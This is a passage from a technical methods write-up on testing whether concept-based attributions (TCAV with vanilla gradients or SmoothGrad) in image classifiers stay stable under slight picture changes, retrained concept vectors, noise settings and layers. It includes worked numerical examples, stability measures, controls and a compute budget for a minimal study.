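| Altered picture | CAV, layer, estimator | Picture, slightly | Sign flips, size of change | Which estimator is steadier | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and Agarwal and colleagues, for input features; proposal for CAVs |
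| Settings | Picture, CAV, layer | σ and n | Attribution at each setting | Whether the sign depends on an arbitrary choice | Yeh and colleagues, for pixel maps; proposal for CAVs |
| Retrained CAV | Picture, gradient, layer | Training pictures or starting values of the CAV | Spread of the attribution | How much instability SmoothGrad cannot remove | Wenkmann and Garreau, Schnoor and colleagues |
| Layer | Pictures, concept, estimators | Layer | Sign flips, rank correlation | Where smoothing makes a difference | Mikriukov and colleagues |
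| Random CAV | Pictures, gradients, layer | Real or random CAV | Same measures for both | Whether the instability is specific to the concept | Kim and colleagues, for class scores; proposal for stability |
| Class score | Pictures, CAVs, layer | Single attributions or the TCAV score | Score, result of the significance test | Whether sign flips cancel across a class | Proposal |
| Finite step | Picture, CAV, layer | Amount of the concept in the activation | Actual change in the logit | Whether the attribution is faithful | Pfau and colleagues; proposal for SmoothGrad |

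The vanilla gradient passes the noise-draw comparison automatically because it is deterministic, and the REVEL paper notes that every deterministic method gets a perfect score on such a test. The comparison can therefore show that n is too small, but not that the vanilla gradient is better.

### Making the altered copies

Only comparing attributions across altered copies of a picture measures gradient instability directly. The analyst makes several altered copies that look the same and get the same predicted class, then computes the vanilla and SmoothGrad attributions for each.

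Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could barely tell. A ResNet classified both versions as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the pixel saliency maps looked very different. They had searched for the alteration that changed the map most, so this example is a worst case. Randomly altered copies show what typically happens, which is usually more relevant to someone explaining ordinary pictures.

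Keeping the same predicted class is a weak requirement. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network in which some altered inputs kept their predicted class even though their internal activations moved close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does. The analyst should therefore record how much each copy's logit and activation changed, and analyse copies with large changes separately.

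The type of alteration matters too. SmoothGrad averages over Gaussian noise, so testing on copies made with Gaussian noise may favour it. A fairer test would add other small changes, such as a one-pixel shift, a slight change in brightness or light image compression. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* used 15 types of corruption, including blur and weather effects, but many of these are plainly visible, so they address the separate question of whether an explanation survives a real change in the picture.

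Both estimators should process the same copies so that the analyst can compare their results pair by pair. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) used such a paired design to compare an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck model, testing both on the same subset of pictures in each repeat.

A stability analysis of SmoothGrad must also specify whether the original and the altered copy receive the same noise. If both receive the same 50 noise patterns, much of the sampling error cancels, and the difference mainly reflects the alteration. If each gets fresh noise, the difference also includes sampling error, as it would for a user who ran the method twice. Suppose the attribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across noisy copies. With n = 50, each smoothed attribution has a standard error of 0.028, so the difference between two independent ones has a standard error of 0.04. If the alteration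 changed the attribution by 0.04, the effect would be indistinguishable from noise in a single pair.

### Measures of change

The **sign-flip rate** is the number of attributions that change sign divided by the total. It needs a confidence interval that treats the picture as the unit, because attributions for several concepts on one picture share a gradient. In ResNet50's first tested layer, SmoothGrad flipped 146 of 1,500 attributions, or 9.7%. If all 1,500 were independent, the 95% interval would run from 8.3% to 11.3%. If the three attributions for each picture always flipped together, there would be only 500 independent observations, and the interval would run from 7.4% to 12.6%. A bootstrap that resamples whole pictures can allow for partial dependence. With no flips among 100 pictures, the true rate could still be about 3%.

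**Flips weighted by magnitude.** With S and S′ as the attributions before and after the change,

weighted flip rate = Σ over flipped attributions (|S| + |S′|) / Σ over all attributions (|S| + |S′|)

In the five-zebra example used to explain CAD, image B flipped from 0.01 to −0.05 and image E from −0.20 to 0.10. The plain flip rate is 40%, but the weighted rate is 0.36/11.96, or 3%. A stability analysis should report both rates, because an analyst who wants to explain image E still needs to know that its sign changed.

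**Rank correlation between concepts.** The analyst ranks the concepts by attribution before and after the change and computes Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. All CAVs must have the same length. Three concepts have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings match perfectly one time in six. The measure becomes useful with perhaps eight or ten concepts.

The **cosine similarity** between g and g′ measures how far the gradient turned, without reference to any concept. A high cosine does not guarantee that the attribution keeps its sign. In the earlier example, adding (0.3, 0.4) to image D's gradient flipped the sign of its attribution, even though the cosine between the old and new gradients is 0.98.

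**Local Lipschitz estimate.** Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio near x. Applied to a concept attribution, this becomes

L(x) = max |S(x) − S(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

A larger value means a less stable attribution. For small inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with up to 200 evaluations per input. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they found that the search took too much computation to run on a whole dataset, so they tried only a few images. With SmoothGrad and n = 50, a search of 200 evaluations would take 10,000 backward passes per image. It would also cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so the result would only be a lower bound on the maximum.

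They also define a version that needs less computation because it uses only pairs of real examples that are close together in the test set. This version suits tabular data better than photographs, since few datasets contain two nearly identical pictures. Neither version has an ideal value, so they use the estimate only to compare methods.

**Relative stability.** Agarwal and colleagues measure changes as proportions, so that methods with different scales are comparable. For an explanation e with one entry per feature,

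relative input stability = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε_min)

The first maximum covers nearby inputs x′ with the same predicted class. The divisions inside the bars are entry by entry, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. Relative representation stability replaces x and x′ in the denominator with internal activations. Relative output stability uses the plain difference between the logits, ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖.

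The study tested these measures on three datasets about credit, criminal justice and income, with 100 test points and 50 altered copies of each. It used random attributions as a control. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average, by 12.7%, when the study measured changes relative to the network's representations.

The formulas need adjusting for TCAV. Dividing entry by entry is impossible because black pixels and many activations after a ReLU are zero. A workable alternative is to divide the length of the whole change by the length of the original vector. The numerator becomes |S − S′|/|S|, which grows very large when S is close to zero, even if the change is tiny. Dividing by the average absolute attribution over the class instead of |S| avoids this problem.

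### A crossed example

Changing the picture and the CAV together in a crossed design separates their effects. The following numbers are invented. They show one picture and one slightly altered copy, with two CAVs trained on different random pictures:

| | Vanilla, original | Vanilla, altered | SmoothGrad, original | SmoothGrad, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV 1 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
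| CAV 2 | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The image effect is the difference between the original and the altered picture for the same CAV. With the vanilla gradient, it is 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40 for CAV 1 and 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40 for CAV 2. With SmoothGrad, it is 0.04 for both. The CAV effect is the difference between the two CAVs for the same picture, and it is 0.10 for both pictures with either method.

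SmoothGrad therefore removes nine tenths of the image effect and none of the CAV effect. The attribution for CAV 1 is now positive for both versions of the picture. The attribution for CAV 2 still changes sign between them, and both values are so close to zero that the analyst should call the result unsettled. Even the positive result for CAV 1 is weak evidence about the concept, because CAV 2 is equally valid and does not reproduce it.

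Comparing the estimators only on the original picture would miss most of this instability. Vanilla and SmoothGrad agree on the sign for both CAVs on that picture, so sign agreement is 100%, but the vanilla attribution changes sign for both CAVs when the picture changes slightly.

How much SmoothGrad appears to improve stability depends on the measure. If the altered copy lies at a distance of 3.9, as with the invisible noise in Smilkov and colleagues' plot, SmoothGrad reduces the change in attribution per unit of distance from 0.10 to 0.01. As a proportion of the original attribution, however, the change for CAV 2 is 200% with both estimators (0.40/0.20 and 0.04/0.02). When divided by the average absolute attribution, which is 0.20 for vanilla and 0.06 for SmoothGrad, the image effect falls from 2.0 to 0.67, but the CAV effect rises from 0.5 to 1.67 because the attributions have shrunk while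 the difference between the CAVs has not.

In this example, the two effects add. In a real network, changing the image may change the attribution more for one CAV than for another. This difference is the Δv·Δg term from the previous section. The analyst should therefore calculate the image effect for each CAV before averaging.

### Retraining, settings and layers

"Retraining" can involve new starting conditions, new random images or new concept images, and experiment reports should specify which. In each case, the useful quantity is the standard deviation of v·g across retrainings, for a single image with a fixed gradient. Schnoor and colleagues warn against using the spread of attributions across different images instead, since attributions can differ between zebra images even if the CAV is known exactly.

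A sensible minimum is to try noise levels of 5%, 10% and 20%. If an attribution keeps its sign at all three, the choice matters little; otherwise, the analyst should report that the sign depends on the noise level. The analyst cannot use stability to decide which level is right, because more smoothing nearly always looks more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) also derives a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's output can change, and this limit shrinks as the noise level σ grows, whether or not the explanation remains useful. The finite-step comparison is a better basis for choosing σ, preferably on pictures that the analyst does not use for the final results.

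Comparing layers requires measures that do not depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation in one layer were doubled and the weights applied to them were halved, the network's output would stay the same, but the gradient at that layer would be half as large, and so would every attribution from a CAV of length 1. Sign-flip rates and rank correlations would not change, so they are safe to compare across layers.

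A layer with stable CAVs can still have unstable gradients. Mikriukov and colleagues' combined stability value for 1D-CAVs was highest in layer 6 of YOLOv5s, at 0.915, but SmoothGrad changed attributions there by 22.5%, compared with 10.9% in layer 9. Even if the CAVs and gradients are both stable, neighbouring layers may give conflicting estimates of a concept's importance, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that they often do. The analyst should choose which layers to report before seeing the results, or report all of them.

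### Random CAVs as a control

A stability analysis should compare the real CAVs with CAVs that are each trained on two sets of random pictures, using the same classifier and the same number of pictures. This is the most informative control for showing whether instability is specific to the concept.

Drawing a random direction is simpler. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) samples every entry from a normal distribution and rescales the vector to length 1. But in a layer with 100,352 activations, such a direction is almost at right angles to any given gradient. The typical attribution is only about 0.3% of the gradient's length, so its sign may flip easily for that reason alone. CAVs trained on random pictures at least point along directions in which real activations differ.

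The same paper also suggests setting the CAV to the network's final-layer weights for a class as a positive control. After the final average pooling, the gradient of that class's logit equals those weights, so the attribution must be positive and identical for every image. Any deviation means the code contains an error.

### From single pictures to a class score

An analysis should count flips in each direction for every concept, since they can cancel out across a class. It should also compute the class score and run the significance test with both the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, using the same CAVs, and repeat this for the altered pictures.

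SmoothGrad can change whether a TCAV score is significantly above 0.5 without changing the score significantly. Suppose the average score is 0.56 with the vanilla gradient and 0.53 with SmoothGrad, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the first score is significantly above 0.5, but the difference between the two may not be significant. To find out, the analyst should subtract the two scores for each CAV and test whether the average difference is zero. This test treats the pictures as fixed. Resampling the pictures as well shows whether the result would hold for other zebra pictures.

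Some small changes can still shift class scores. *GCAV* (2025) reports that an adversarial attack raised the TCAV score for "dotted" in one layer of GoogLeNet from 0.52 to 0.96. Because the attack targeted the explanation, the size of this shift doesn't indicate how much ordinary noise would change the score. But it does show that averaging over a class doesn't protect the score when the changes all push it in the same direction.

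### Why a constant attribution would pass

The worthless procedure from the first section always returns +1, so its result stays the same across repeated runs, altered pictures, different noise levels, retrained CAVs and different layers. Its sign-flip rate, local Lipschitz estimate and relative stability are all zero, which is the best possible value. Only the random-CAV control would give a reason to doubt the procedure, because random vectors would also get +1.

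A slightly more complex method could also pass that control by replacing every picture's gradient with one fixed vector u and returning v·u. Real and random CAVs would then get different attributions, but each CAV's attribution would be the same for every picture. SmoothGrad can come close to this behaviour when σ is very large, as in the example with the kink.

General reliability scores have the same weakness. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, define a score of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation under small alterations. A constant explanation has Δ = 0 and gets the maximum score of 1. In their benchmark, ERI-Bench, measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information were more reliable than widely used attribution methods, but the dependence measures describe a whole dataset and don't explain single predictions.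 Sengupta and colleagues intend the score to complement tests of faithfulness.

The finite-step comparison is such a test. It checks whether adding tv to the activation moves the logit in the direction the attribution predicts. A natural unit for t is the difference between the concept pictures' average position along v and the random pictures' average. If striped pictures average 6 along v and random pictures average 2, a step of 4 adds a typical amount of "striped", and a step of 1 adds a quarter of that.

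Each step should go in both directions, because a slope implies that adding and removing the concept have equal and opposite effects. For the function with the kink at a = 0.9, the average slope over a step of 0.5 in each direction is −0.2. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gave a close value of −0.26, while the vanilla gradient was +1. For a step of 0.05 in each direction, the average slope is +1, which matches the vanilla gradient exactly.

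The same check could overturn the result of the crossed example. Suppose adding the concept along CAV 1 lowers the logit for both the original and the altered picture. SmoothGrad's attributions of +0.12 and +0.08 would then agree in sign but both be wrong, while the less stable vanilla gradient would have the correct sign for one picture.

Scoring stability and faithfulness separately reveals such cases. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited an image-segmentation model and a vision-language model, both used to extract concepts such as blood vessels from photographs of the retina. The segmentation model located concepts better, but the vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image defects, a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden.

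### A minimum design

A small study can cover all nine comparisons for one class with 100 pictures, two altered copies of each, three layers and five concepts. Each layer has 60 CAVs, with ten retrained for each concept and ten random ones as a control. Five concepts are few for rank correlations, but adding more requires no extra backward passes.

The analyst should train all the CAVs first, so that each backward pass can be used for all 60 vectors in all three layers without storing every gradient. The analyst can also save the attribution for each noisy copy, not just the average, to make two more comparisons without extra backward passes. The spread across the 50 copies gives SmoothGrad's standard error, and averages over the first 10, 25 and 50 copies show the effect of n.

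| Part of the study | Calculation | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 300 pictures, including altered copies | 300 |
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 300 pictures × 50 noisy copies | 15,000 |
| SmoothGrad, 5% and 20% noise | 25 originals and one altered copy of each, × 50 × 2 | 5,000 |
| Retrained and random CAVs | Reuse the gradients | 0 |
| Finite steps | Forward passes only | 0 |
| Total | | 20,300 |

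The finite steps need one CAV per concept and five random CAVs, with two step lengths in both directions. For 100 pictures and three layers, that makes 100 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 12,000 forward passes through the upper network. Repeating all the backward passes for every vector and layer would take 20,300 × 180, or about 3.7 million passes.

With even less compute, the analyst can start with the 300 vanilla passes and the finite steps. If altering the picture flips few signs and retraining the CAV flips many, SmoothGrad can do little to help, and the effort should go into better CAVs. If altering the picture flips many signs, the next step is the 15,000 passes at 10% noise. These numbers are a starting point and don't guarantee precision. Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalibrating sample sizes for each new architecture, layer and implementation, and the same caution applies to n and σ.

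A report of the results should include:

- the layer, the type of CAV, the classifier that produced it, and the number of concept and random pictures;
- σ in pixel units, n, whether the noisy pixels were clipped, and whether altered copies shared the same noise;
- the type and size of each alteration, and how much it changed the logit;
- sign flips in each direction for every concept, with intervals that treat pictures as units, and the weighted flip rate;
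- the image effect and the CAV effect in the same units, for both estimators and for random CAVs;
- TCAV scores and significance tests for both estimators, with the paired difference between them;
- the share of attributions with the right sign for each finite step, including steps along random CAVs;
- the share of attributions that remain unsettled because their sign changes with the noise draw, the altered copy or the retrained CAV.
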